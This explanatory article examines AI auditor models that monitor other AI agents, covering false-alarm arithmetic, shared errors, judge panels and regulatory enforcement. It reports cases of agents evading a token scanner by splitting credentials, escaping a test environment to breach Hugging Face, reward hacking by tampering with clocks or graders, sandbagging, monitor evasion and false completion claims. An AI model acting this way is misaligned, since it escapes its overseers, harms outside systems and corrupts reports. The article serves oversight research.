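# Failure modes of using AI systems to enforce rules on other AI systems

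## What it means for one AI system to enforce rules on another

Automated enforcement among AI systems uses one AI system to check whether another follows a rule, and to trigger a consequence when it does not. The checking system is the auditor model. The system whose behaviour or records it checks is the audited model, and the company that trained either of them is that model's developer. The rule can be a customer's instruction, a company policy or a statute. Much of the demand comes from the spread of AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own by running commands, browsing the web and changing files. Agents log their actions, and these logs have become too long and too numerous for people to read.

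Enforcement of any kind follows a chain from a rule to the evidence, and then through detection, judgement, sanction and appeal. In parking enforcement, the rule is on a sign, the evidence is a car parked in breach of it, a warden notices the car, an official decides that this was an offence, and the driver is fined and can appeal to a tribunal. If a machine takes over from the warden, only the detection step changes, and the others still have to work.

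### One agent's log, from rule to appeal

OpenAI runs an auditor of this kind on agents that use its Astra models. If a customer tells an agent to clear out old files and the agent starts deleting a live database, the rule to enforce is the customer's own instruction. According to OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for programmers, the system checks whether an agent is interpreting its instructions properly in consequential situations, such as transferring or accessing sensitive data or making destructive changes. It reviews the agent's reasoning and actions asynchronously, meaning it works alongside the agent and does not approve each action in advance. When it detects a potential problem, it can stop the conversation.

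The sanction takes effect before any person has judged the case, much as a bank blocks a card after a strange purchase and then phones the customer. OpenAI's help page *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?* tells users to open a panel named "Review findings", compare the explanation with what they wanted done, and leave the task stopped if they cannot decide. Where the product offers the choice, a user who thinks the agent acted correctly can let it continue under the same monitoring. Not everyone has this form of appeal. On mobile devices, and for customers whose data OpenAI does not retain, the conversation may end for good without a detailed explanation. Software that uses the model through OpenAI's API also has no general way to resume a stopped conversation.

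Detection and the first sanction are therefore automatic, while people write the rule, judge the flag and repair the damage. Repair can be hard because stopping an agent does not undo what it has already done, and the agent may have deleted the database before the monitor reacts. OpenAI warns that a flag does not prove that the agent disobeyed, and that the monitor can miss problems or flag legitimate work. The system does not cover requests made through the Chat Completions interface, and some other requests can produce an alert but no automatic stop.

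An episode in OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) shows why an auditor should read a whole log and not just check actions one at a time. An internal model built for very long tasks tried to get other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner blocked the attempt after detecting an authentication token, a string that works much like a password. The model then split the token into two fragments, disguised them and reassembled them at run time, so that the complete string never appeared in one place. Each step could look acceptable on its own. After this and similar incidents, OpenAI paused access and added a monitor that follows the entire session.

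OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, and the safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct. OpenAI rated everything they missed as low in severity, although one miss was a command that would have killed every process the model had permission to kill on its machine if the command had not timed out. The result is encouraging, but it rests on few cases, a replayed model does not always repeat its misbehaviour, and OpenAI both built the monitor and graded the results.

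Enforcement can fail even after a monitoring system detects a problem, because someone still has to act on the alert. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, an online repository of AI models and datasets, to steal the hidden answers to their own evaluation, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* (2026). A cybersecurity monitoring tool had sent OpenAI an alert on June 27. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such signs, and Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) adds that OpenAI learned of the breach only a week after it happened.

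### False alarms, misses, ground truth and capture

An auditor can go wrong in the same ways as a smoke detector. A false alarm occurs when the auditor flags a violation where there is none, like a detector that goes off because of burnt toast. A miss is a violation that the auditor does not flag, like a smouldering mattress that fails to set off the detector. The ground truth is the correct answer about a case, established independently of the auditor under test. For the smoke detector, the ground truth is whether there was a fire, which someone has to check in person because pressing the test button again can't establish it.

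Capture is a different problem, in which the audited party gains influence over the auditor's findings, as a restaurant might by giving its hygiene inspector free meals. The inspector's report will then be unreliable even if the inspector is good at spotting violations.

In the example of the deleted database, the correct answer depends on what the customer wanted deleted, and testers can ask the customer. With a statute, there may be nobody to ask, and competent lawyers may disagree about the correct answer. This makes an AI that audits legal compliance harder to test than a smoke detector, however good the AI is.

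### Who operates the auditor

Developers already use AI to monitor their own models. *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates advanced AI systems, describes monitors in use at AI companies, third-party organisations and governments during training, evaluation and deployment. Some of this monitoring happens too long after the event to prevent anything. OpenAI's alignment research blog, for example, describes AI judges that search conversations for breaches of its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were roughly twice as likely to contain a breach, so the judges can search those first. Here, one company writes the rules, trains the audited model, runs the judges and decides what to do about their findings.

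There are also outside auditors that use AI tools, according to METR. They need the developer's cooperation to see internal records, and their visits may be short. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), on the Hugging Face breach, drew on six days of work at OpenAI's premises. An outside auditor can publish a finding or withhold its approval, but someone else usually decides whether to impose a sanction.

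A public regulator that uses AI to enforce AI rules is so far only a proposal. The government monitors that METR mentions track how AI systems behave, which covers detection and evidence. No regulator is known to have based a sanction under an AI law on an auditor model's finding. The regulators that do use AI in enforcement mostly supervise banks and markets, where they use it to monitor firms and traders.

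Practice in the European Union, which has the most developed AI statute, is far from the proposal. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists the tools that support enforcement of the AI Act: a complaint form, a secure channel for whistleblowers and a channel for companies that build on someone else's model. A panel of 60 independent experts gives scientific support. All of these depend on people noticing something and reporting or assessing it.

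### Volume, speed and small staffs

The volume of this work is reason enough to want machines doing it, and the need for speed is another. OpenAI noticed suspicious internal activity on July 19 and connected it with the attack on Hugging Face the next day, according to the timeline in *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, which also quotes the company's call for safeguards that "operate at the speed of the AI agents themselves". A human inspecting an incident a week later can reconstruct what happened and perhaps assign blame, but cannot prevent it.

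Legal scholars have reached a similar view. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, examine British rules for content platforms and financial services, data protection law and the EU's AI Act. These regimes assume that people inside the regulated firm know the risks of an activity and control how it proceeds. Both assumptions weaken when an agent receives a goal and chooses how to pursue it, and supervision after the fact becomes an ineffective way to manage risk. They propose making regulation active instead of reactive. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, similarly argue that the AI Act's intermittent oversight does not equip regulators to monitor agents and intervene when necessary. They add that governing agents effectively requires technical expertise and spending that governments struggle to provide.

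The EU AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) lists these powers in order of severity. The office can demand technical documentation, training data summaries and other compliance records from any provider of a general-purpose model. If these are not enough, it can evaluate the model directly, with outside experts and access that extends to source code. It can then require the provider to reduce a risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. It can also impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

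The unit that evaluates the most advanced models employs 36 people, The Next Web reports. In May five members of the European Parliament warned the Commission that the office's resources did not match its tasks. The office and its external evaluators had also struggled to get access to some models, including Anthropic's Mythos. Brando Benifei, the Parliament's lead on AI, complained after the Hugging Face breach that "we learned of it from a corporate blog". More staff would help, and Christoph cites a recommendation that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030. But an auditor model would do little to solve the access problem, because it needs the same records that the human evaluators could not get.

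The office's first requests for information will set a pattern. Before the powers took effect, Christoph wrote that the office could either ask every company that had signed the EU's voluntary Code of Practice to show how it was meeting its commitments, or wait for a specific failure. Asking every company would establish a routine and reveal gaps early. It would also give a small unit a great deal to read, and the appeal of automated reading is clearest here. The European Commission's announcement on the day after the powers began does not report any request to a provider.

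### The case for automating compliance

The strongest economic argument comes from O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), two lawyers who say they generally take opposite sides in the debate over AI regulation. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* notes that California put the initial cost of complying with its consumer privacy law at about $55 billion, and cites a study finding that the average firm spends 1.34% of its labour costs on regulatory tasks. Much of this work is done on computers, and future AI systems should be able to do a growing share of it cheaply. The paper calls this automated compliance. For AI regulation, it could include safety evaluations, searches for flaws in a model, incident monitoring and transparency reports. But an AI agent cannot guard a data centre in person or shorten a required wait of several months before a model's release.

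From this they derive a bargain about timing. Supporters of regulation fear that it will come too late, and opponents fear that it will come too early and stifle useful work. An automatability trigger is a clause under which a law takes effect only once AI can carry out the compliance work accurately and at low cost. The two authors print an example in Lawfare's *AI Will Automate Compliance. How Can AI Policy Capitalize?*, for a hypothetical law against exporting neural networks with certain risky capabilities. The law would begin to apply one month after the US Secretary of Commerce determined that an automated system existed which

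- could decide whether a given network fell under the law;
- had a false positive rate and a false negative rate of at most 1% each;
- was available to all affected firms on fair terms, for no more than $10,000 per evaluation;
- produced a readable summary for human review.

The figures are placeholders, but the reasoning does not depend on them. An AI system able to pass this test would be fairly advanced, so the law would not take effect far too early. Less capable systems probably pose less risk, so the delay would do little harm, at least for dangers that grow with general capability. A price ceiling would also keep the law from favouring large firms. O'Keefe and Frazier concede that a reluctant Secretary could put off the determination, and that some risks may appear before the tools are available.

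The 1% thresholds pose another difficulty. Measuring an error rate requires a collection of networks whose legal status is already certain, and someone must build and pay for that collection before the trigger can work. The argument is also mainly about automating the regulated firm's work. O'Keefe and Frazier treat automation by the regulator as a complement that would make automated compliance more effective. They do suggest one way to connect the two: a regulator could accept proper use of an approved compliance tool as rebuttable evidence that a firm has complied. The tool's verdicts, including mistaken ones, would then carry legal weight.

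*Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026), by the Cambridge computer scientists Marino and Lane, argues that no amount of human effort could keep future AI systems in compliance, even with unlimited funding. A modern system may combine dozens of models, many from outside suppliers, and it changes constantly, so it is likely to have changed by the time human assessors finish their work. Marino and Lane conclude that compliance must become computational, with algorithms that run throughout the life of the AI system.

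The design has two parts, an Inspector and a Mechanic. The Inspector receives information about the system and decides whether it complies. If it does not, the Inspector sends a diagnosis to the Mechanic, which edits the data, code or model and calls the Inspector again. The loop repeats until the Inspector finds compliance. For this to work, the Inspector's information must be complete, current and verifiable. Verification remains an open research problem because training data often come from untrusted suppliers. The diagnosis must also be specific enough for the Mechanic to act on, for example by identifying which dataset breaches which provision.

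Marino and Lane use "false positive" for a wrong finding of compliance, which is a miss in the terms defined above. They consider it the worse error because the Mechanic then leaves a real defect unfixed. They also note that an independent auditor or a regulator could operate the Inspector. That would provide an external check, but the outsider might see less of the system and so give a vaguer diagnosis.

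The paper's argument that manual checks cannot keep pace is persuasive for systems that change daily, but it does not show that an automated check would be right. The paper proposes a design and a benchmark but does not test a working enforcer. In its design, the loop ends when the Inspector classifies the system as compliant, even if that classification is wrong.

An automated enforcer can fail in at least five ways. When violations are rare, even an accurate auditor model can give its reviewers too many false alarms to handle while missing real violations. An auditor model that resembles the audited model may share its mistakes and approve errors it should catch. An auditor may also accept the audited model's account of events without checking what the model actually did. A developer that builds, chooses or pays for the auditor can gain influence over its findings. Finally, an audited system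 can adapt to an auditor it has become familiar with and get better verdicts without complying any better.

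## False alarms and missed violations when violations are rare

An auditor model usually scores each case for how suspicious it looks, and someone sets the threshold score at which a case is flagged. METR (2025), for example, asked its AI monitors to rate agents' logs from 0 to 10. A threshold of 3 catches more violations than a threshold of 8, but it also flags more innocent runs. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, so reducing both requires a better auditor. The threshold is also less useful if the scores bunch together. METR's monitors rarely gave a score between the two extremes, so moving the threshold within that range would have changed few flags.

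Recall is the share of real violations that the auditor flags. The false-positive rate is the share of compliant cases that it flags, and precision is the share of its flags that are real violations. Precision depends on how common violations are as well as on the auditor. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), a test of AI monitors, calls the false-positive rate the "False Alarm Rate". With a 5% false alarm rate, nearly all of the alarms may be wrong if violations are rare, though a reader could take the rate to mean that 95% of them are right.

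### The arithmetic of rare violations

Suppose agents complete a million runs and 1,000 break a rule. An auditor with 80% recall catches 800 violations and misses 200. If its false-positive rate is 5%, it also flags 49,950 of the 999,000 compliant runs, so only about 1.6% of its flags are correct. Reviewers who spent ten minutes on each flag would need about 8,500 hours, more than four years of full-time work for one person. With a false-positive rate of 0.1% and the same recall, there would be 999 false alarms and about 44% of the flags would be correct.

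Judging an alarm without considering how rare violations are is an example of what psychologists call the base-rate fallacy. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can predict that an agent is about to misbehave, reports precision assuming that 8% of cases are malicious. This figure is the rate of malicious requests by users, used because the rate of misbehaviour by models is not known. None of the models evaluated had both few misses and high enough precision for reliable use.

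A similar assumption makes the results of *StepShield* (2026), a benchmark for detecting rogue agents, look better than they might be in practice. Its AI judge had 95.4% recall and a 5.6% false-positive rate. In the test set, 8.1% of runs were rogue, so about 60% of the judge's flags were correct. A cruder detector that matched fixed patterns had 86% recall but flagged 78% of the innocent runs, so only 9% of its flags were correct. But if only one run in a thousand were rogue, fewer than 2% of the AI judge's flags would be correct.

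How often violations occur depends on the rule and on whose agents are examined. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study for the research organisation Transluce, used an AI judge to examine 8,600 real coding sessions. Severe monitor evasion, in which the agent weakened monitoring or review without the user's permission, occurred in 1.9% of sessions from a public collection and 0.0% of Transluce's own sessions. The most serious violations may be much rarer. Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts from cybersecurity evaluations and found three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, a rate of about 0.002%.

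The table shows what share of flags would be right at these rates, for an auditor with 80% recall.

| Share of runs that break the rule | 5% false-positive rate | 1% false-positive rate | 0.1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 58% | 87% | 99% |
| 2% | 25% | 62% | 94% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 7% | 44% |
| 0.002% | 0.03% | 0.2% | 1.6% |

About half of the flags are right when the false-positive rate equals the recall multiplied by the share of runs that break the rule. If one run in a thousand breaks the rule and recall is 80%, that rate is about 0.08%.

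### Tests on METR's labelled logs

METR had begun using AI monitors in its own evaluations of advanced models but had no ground truth to check them against. It therefore built MALT (Manually-reviewed Agentic Labeled Transcripts), a dataset of 10,919 logs from 21 models working on software and research tasks. Most of the labels concern reward hacking, in which an agent gets a good score by exploiting a flaw in the task or ignoring its constraints, and sandbagging, in which it deliberately performs worse than it could.

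People reviewed 2,690 of the logs and found 1,014 benign. The reward hacking examples are genuine, but there are only 103. METR searched its existing logs for sandbagging and found none, so it instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to underperform and had another model remove any mention of the instruction from the reasoning. METR warns that these examples are often obvious and that real sandbagging could be much harder to spot.

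METR chose its threshold based on how much its staff could read. It estimated that they could handle a false-positive rate of around 5% during an evaluation. At that rate, its best monitors caught 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging. Hiding the agent's reasoning from the monitor made sandbagging harder to detect but made little difference for reward hacking, which usually leaves traces in the code.

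Some of the misses were basic. One agent, asked to make a program run faster, tampered with the clock to cut the program's measured running time a thousandfold. The monitor, OpenAI's o4-mini, gave the log a score of 0 on the grounds that the agent had not interfered with any timers.

Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, repeated METR's tests a year later with newer models. Their auditors were GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, which METR had also used, and GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. At a 5% false-positive rate, the strongest auditors caught nearly all of the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging. Every auditor recognised the reward hacking in one case where OpenAI's o3 had rewritten the function that graded its work so that the work would always pass.

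These figures are weak evidence that newer models make better auditors, even though they look better than METR's for reward hacking. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* reports that GPT-5, which was also METR's best monitor in 2025, caught 98% of the reward hacking. With so few examples, much of the gap could come from differences in which logs the two teams scored. Detection of sandbagging hardly changed, at 71% to 81% according to OpenTools.

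Hall and Thompson also added a second dataset, of risky behaviour by agents working for real users, and paid particular attention to false alarms. They got more false alarms as they tried harder to catch every violation. OpenTools reports 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches, so 40% of the flags were correct. Auditors with a 5% false-positive rate would produce about this ratio if 3% or 4% of runs broke a rule. If violations were rarer, a much smaller share of the same auditors' flags would be correct.

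MALT cannot show whether an auditor is good enough for those rarer violations. It contains more misbehaviour than any real workload is likely to, because METR searched for it and deliberately produced much of it. If an auditor caught 78% of the 1,505 prompted runs and flagged 5% of the 1,014 benign ones, about 96% of its flags would be right. The benign set is also too small to measure very low false-positive rates. An auditor with a rate of 0.1% would flag about one of the 1,014 runs on average, but could easily flag none or three by chance.

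### Auditors that refuse to audit

Two of the models Hall and Thompson tried, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused to label the logs at all. The researchers suspected that a different prompt would have worked, but kept close to METR's original wording so that the results would be comparable. Their suspicion is plausible, since Zhang had used Opus 5 as the judge in the Transluce study two months earlier, with different and much more detailed instructions.

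A refusal is easy to fix if someone notices it, but an automated pipeline could treat a log with no verdict as one that wasn't flagged, and so miss any violations in it. Refusals could also be concentrated in the logs that matter most, for example if a model declines to read about hacking. An operator can guard against this by counting refusals separately and sending the affected logs to another auditor or a person.

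### What a flood of flags does to review

In the example with a 5% false-positive rate, reviewers would see about 62 false alarms for every real violation. A reviewer who dismissed every flag unread would be right more than 98% of the time but would miss all 800 violations the auditor had caught. With so many false alarms, reviewers have good reason to skim, and their overall accuracy would not reveal that they were skimming.

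Managers can reduce the load by raising the threshold, but the system will then miss some violations it would have caught. They can also add automated checks that dismiss flags before a person sees them. If a second check keeps 90% of the real violations and 5% of the false alarms, the 800 catches become 720 and the 49,950 false alarms become about 2,500. A third check with the same error rates leaves 648 catches and about 125 false alarms, so 84% of the remaining flags are right. However, overall recall falls from 80% to 65%. The calculation assumes that each check makes its mistakes independently of the others, which is doubtful when similar models perform the checks.

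Developers build their monitoring this way. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers that come before any human response: probes that read a model's internal activity, a reviewing model, an investigative agent and an automated investigation. IT Brief Australia reports that an earlier version of OpenAI's monitoring covered tens of millions of internal coding sessions in five months and raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, many caused by staff deliberately testing it. A small team can read that many alerts carefully.

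The low number does not measure how much the system missed. OpenAI reported that its monitor had flagged everything that employees reported independently. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, points out that this means little if employees notice only the obvious cases. GovAI has a similar objection to Anthropic's figures. Anthropic publishes how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks, which are logs written to contain the harmful actions a misaligned model might take, but not how often those flags pass the later filters and reach a person. In the example above, that would be like reporting 80% recall when recall for the whole pipeline was 65%.

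Good measurements of human review are harder to find. GovAI recommends that companies publish the share of synthetic attacks that reach reviewers and the share of those that reviewers escalate. Until they do, the claim that overloaded reviewers of AI logs let violations through is a reasonable inference without much direct evidence.

Some violations are missed whatever the scoring threshold, because the auditor never receives the evidence. When Anthropic scanned 141,000 transcripts, it used an AI agent to search for relevant material because of the volume and because it wanted to disclose incidents quickly. The search missed a set of transcripts in which Claude had also had internet access. Anthropic found them in August 2026 while preparing material for METR, and they contained a fourth incident, from January.

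A team with limited time can also rank cases by suspicion and read only the top ones. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested this on agents that claimed to have completed a task when they had not. When reviewers could read 10% of the runs, the best AI judge showed them 13% of the false claims. A simple statistical classifier based on word frequencies found 72%, and it took about a millisecond per run, compared with four seconds for the judge. Still, half of the runs the classifier flagged were false alarms. The comparison covers one benchmark and one kind of failure, but it suggests that the most capable model is not always the best tool for ranking cases.

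Training an auditor to find more problems can increase false alarms. *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning* (Rosu and Wang, 2026) reports that one early version of the training rewarded auditor models for how concerning their findings looked, and another rewarded them for identifying behaviours the researchers had planted. The auditors learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions they had not established. Rosu and Wang got better results by having a judge compare pairs of investigations, but they also had to include models with nothing to find. Such models made up half of the training in their best version, and the auditor's score for avoiding false positives stayed above 99%.

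### Estimating how common violations are

Hall and Thompson consider the AI auditors they tested unsuitable where it is very important to catch nearly every violation, but extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is on average. Such an estimate requires knowing how many false flags to expect, but not which flags are false.

The standard correction comes from epidemiology, where Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 for imperfect medical tests. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets it out for AI judges. The share of runs that the auditor flags is made up of real violations it catches and compliant runs it flags by mistake:

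flag rate = recall × violation rate + false-positive rate × (1 − violation rate)

Solving for the violation rate gives

violation rate = (flag rate − false-positive rate) ÷ (recall − false-positive rate)

In the example of a million runs, the auditor flags 5.075% of them. Subtracting the 5% false-positive rate leaves 0.075%, and dividing by 0.75 gives 0.1%, the true violation rate. An auditor whose flags are wrong 98 times out of 100 can still give an accurate estimate of that rate if its error rates are known exactly.

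*Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) applies the correction to security flaws in "skills", add-on packages for AI agents. The detector flagged 26.1% of them. In a validation set of 200 skills, it caught 52 of the 63 vulnerable ones and wrongly flagged 8 of the 137 safe ones. The corrected estimate was 26.5%, close to the raw figure because the misses and false alarms nearly cancelled out.

The correction is much less reliable when violations are rare. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026), on the use of AI to label online content, shows that the error then comes mostly from the false-positive rate and recall hardly matters. Suppose the auditor in the example flags 5.075% of runs and has a false-positive rate of 5%, but its developer measured that rate as 4.9%. The formula now gives 0.23%, more than twice the true violation rate. If the developer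 measured it as 5.1%, the formula gives a negative number. Measuring a 5% rate to within a tenth of a percentage point would take about 180,000 runs known to be compliant. With MALT's 1,014 reviewed benign runs, the developer could measure it only to within about 1.3 percentage points.

This seriously limits Hall and Thompson's reply. With a 5% false-positive rate, their auditors could usefully estimate misbehaviour that occurs in a tenth of runs, but not misbehaviour that occurs in one run per thousand.

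An auditor with a very low false-positive rate largely avoids the problem, and Zhang's study shows how to get some evidence that an auditor's rate is low. The judge flagged severe monitor evasion in 0.0% of 3,671 Transluce sessions. Since that figure includes false alarms, the judge's false-positive rate on those sessions must have been close to zero. If it was equally low on the public sessions, most of the 1.9% flagged there were real cases of severe evasion by the standard of Zhang's rubric. To keep false positives low, Zhang had a second model argue against each severe verdict while the rubric was being refined, and people reviewed the disagreements.

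Low recall also makes violations look rarer than they are. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined an AI judge that checked agents handling transactions with customers, and found that it caught only about a fifth of the kinds of defect that people had identified. If a judge catches a fifth of violations and flags 10% of cases with no false alarms, the true rate is around 50% (10% divided by one fifth). On one set of conversations the judge in the study flagged nothing, so the true rate could have been almost anything, and the only way to estimate it was for people to read some of the unflagged cases. The paper also warns against mixing units, because its recall figure counts kinds of defect, while this calculation needs the share of defective conversational turns that the judge catches.

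An auditor that barely separates violations from compliant cases also gives unreliable estimates of how common violations are. Correcting the estimate for the auditor's errors involves dividing by its recall minus its false-positive rate, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the correction becomes unstable when this difference is small. With 30% recall and a 25% false-positive rate, the difference is 0.05, so an error of one percentage point in the flag rate moves the estimate by 20 points.

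Finally, error rates measured on one set of cases have to hold for the cases under study. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used an AI judge to decide whether pairs of comments on scientific papers made similar points. The researchers measured the judge's errors on 164 pairs and applied the resulting correction to 65,704. The smaller set contained no pairs in which people had written both comments, so the researchers had to assume that the judge was equally accurate on those pairs, which they call "a plausible but untested assumption".

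Changes in the violation rate are easier to measure than the rate itself, because a constant false-positive rate adds the same amount to every month's figure and cancels out when months are compared. But if the developer updates the auditor model, or the agents start doing a different kind of work, the false-positive rate can shift and look like a change in behaviour. To catch such shifts, the content-labelling system described in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* continually checks the AI's labels against human ones. It normally reports the uncorrected figure, and corrects it once the false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate of violations. In the example of a million runs, the false-positive rate is almost equal to the measured rate.

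## Errors that the auditor and the audited model share

Suppose a company forbids its agents to send customer data outside the company. An agent uploads a customer list to an online spreadsheet service because it does not count that service as "outside". If the auditor model that reads the log interprets the word the same way, it passes the upload, however good it is at catching other breaches. An auditor's recall on violations in general can therefore be higher than its recall on the violations that a particular agent commits.

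Shared errors are also hard to notice because, when the auditor and the agent agree, the record looks the same whether both are right or both are wrong. If the auditor flags an action that the agent treated as acceptable, a person can look at the case and decide which of them is right.

### The arithmetic of false agreement

False agreement is the event that two models both accept the same false claim, so that nothing is flagged. In enforcement, the false claim is usually that an action complied with the rule. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give its rate as

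FA = p1·p2 + ρ·√(p1(1−p1))·√(p2(1−p2))

Here p1 and p2 are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ is their error correlation. If ρ is 0, one model being wrong about a claim makes the other no more or less likely to be wrong about it. The more often the two are wrong about the same claims, the higher ρ is. The first part of the formula is the overlap expected by chance, and the rest is due to correlation.

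If an agent and its auditor each accept 10% of false claims and their errors are independent, both accept 1% of them. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, both accept 3.7%. The extra 2.7 percentage points are the correlation multiplied by the standard deviation of each model's errors (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). Of every ten false claims that the agent accepts, an independent auditor would object to nine and the correlated auditor to about six. In the worst case, the auditor accepts every false claim that the agent accepts.

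An auditor that differs more from the agent can still be a worse choice if it is less accurate. If the operator replaces the correlated auditor with one that has a lower ρ of 0.2 but accepts 20% of false claims, false agreement rises from 3.7% to 4.4%.

The same arithmetic applies to a series of automated checks that filter flags before a person sees them. In the example of a million runs, two further checks cut 49,950 false alarms to about 125 if the checks' errors are independent. If those errors have a correlation of 0.3, about 840 false alarms remain, and the share of remaining flags that are correct falls from 84% to 44%.

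### How similar models' mistakes are

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On Helm, a leaderboard run by Stanford, each multiple-choice question had three wrong options. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with one third for random picking. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Random picking is an easy baseline to exceed, because some wrong options are tempting to anyone, including people.

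Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models. On Helm, sharing a company was associated with about 2 percentage points more agreement, and a one-standard-deviation rise in either model's accuracy with about 5. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, sharing a company had the stronger association, at about 7 points compared with about 1 for the same rise in accuracy. Some pairs also agreed often for no apparent reason. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

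Kim and colleagues' 60% figure shows that models have many misconceptions in common, but it cannot be used as the value of ρ in the formula for false agreement. An auditor usually gives a yes-or-no verdict, which leaves only one way to be wrong, so two auditors that are both wrong always agree. The relevant measure for them is how often their errors fall on the same cases.

In a test where one model's answers served as the answer key for grading others, the judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself because it marked their shared mistakes as correct. The overstatement was often larger for models from the judge's own company, which matters when a developer supplies the auditor for its own models. The judge also understated the accuracy of models better than itself. An auditor weaker than the audited model can therefore raise false alarms where the audited model is right and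 miss errors where both are wrong.

The problem may grow as models improve. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) introduced CAPA, a measure of model similarity. Two accurate models often agree because both are usually right, so CAPA counts only agreement beyond what independent models of the same accuracy would show. It also accounts for which wrong answer each model favours, and how strongly. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each one with models from other developers in its band. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. AI judges also gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after Goel and colleagues corrected for those models' accuracy.

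When many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms, which researchers call algorithmic monoculture, their mistakes tend to fall on the same people or cases. Kim and colleagues simulated this with 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for a job. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% would have received no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% received none. Some of those applicants were presumably poor matches for any of the firms, so not all of the 20% is error. But the simulation suggests that if developers, outside auditors and regulators all used auditor models with similar blind spots, a violation that got past the developer's monitor would be likely to get past the regulator's too.

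### Panels of judges

An operator might hope to outvote individual errors with a panel of several auditor models. The idea goes back to Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. If every juror is right more than half the time and they err independently, a majority vote becomes almost certain to be right as the jury grows. Correlated errors weaken this effect, and the effective number of votes expresses by how much:

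n_eff = k / (1 + (k−1)φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average error correlation across all pairs. The panel is equivalent to k independent judges if φ is 0, and to one judge if φ is 1.

| Average error correlation (φ) | 3 judges | 9 judges | 21 judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 9 | 21 |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 7.0 |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| 0.4 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 2.3 |

However many judges join, the effective number cannot exceed 1/φ, which is 2.5 votes when φ is 0.4.

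In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured φ, the correlation between judges' errors, for nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The judges read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and their majority answer served as the ground truth. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent votes. The panel was right on 72.0% of the pairs and its best member on 71.8%. In Kohli's simulation, a panel of independent judges with the same individual error rates reached about 94%.

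All nine judges agreed on 319 pairs and were right on 90.9% of them, whereas independent judges who all agreed would almost never have been wrong. If an operator sent only split verdicts to human reviewers, nobody would catch the one in eleven unanimous verdicts that was wrong. Rewording the prompt made almost no difference, and asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors slightly more correlated. Weighting the votes by each judge's accuracy recovered very little of the accuracy lost to shared errors.

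Models show a similar pattern on legal questions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly 98.4% of the time, but those that failed picked the same wrong option in 87% of cases. Finding the best model requires ground truth, so these results do not mean that an operator should always prefer one model to a panel.

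A panel of AI judges can be accurate even when its votes are equivalent to only a few independent ones. *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Amazon researchers built to check whether product descriptions support statements such as "the colour is silver". They combined seven models with three prompts each to make 21 judges, whose votes were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes. The majority verdict still matched the final labels 95.0% of the time, and no single judge did better. An expert reviewed 100 of the unanimous verdicts and found no errors.

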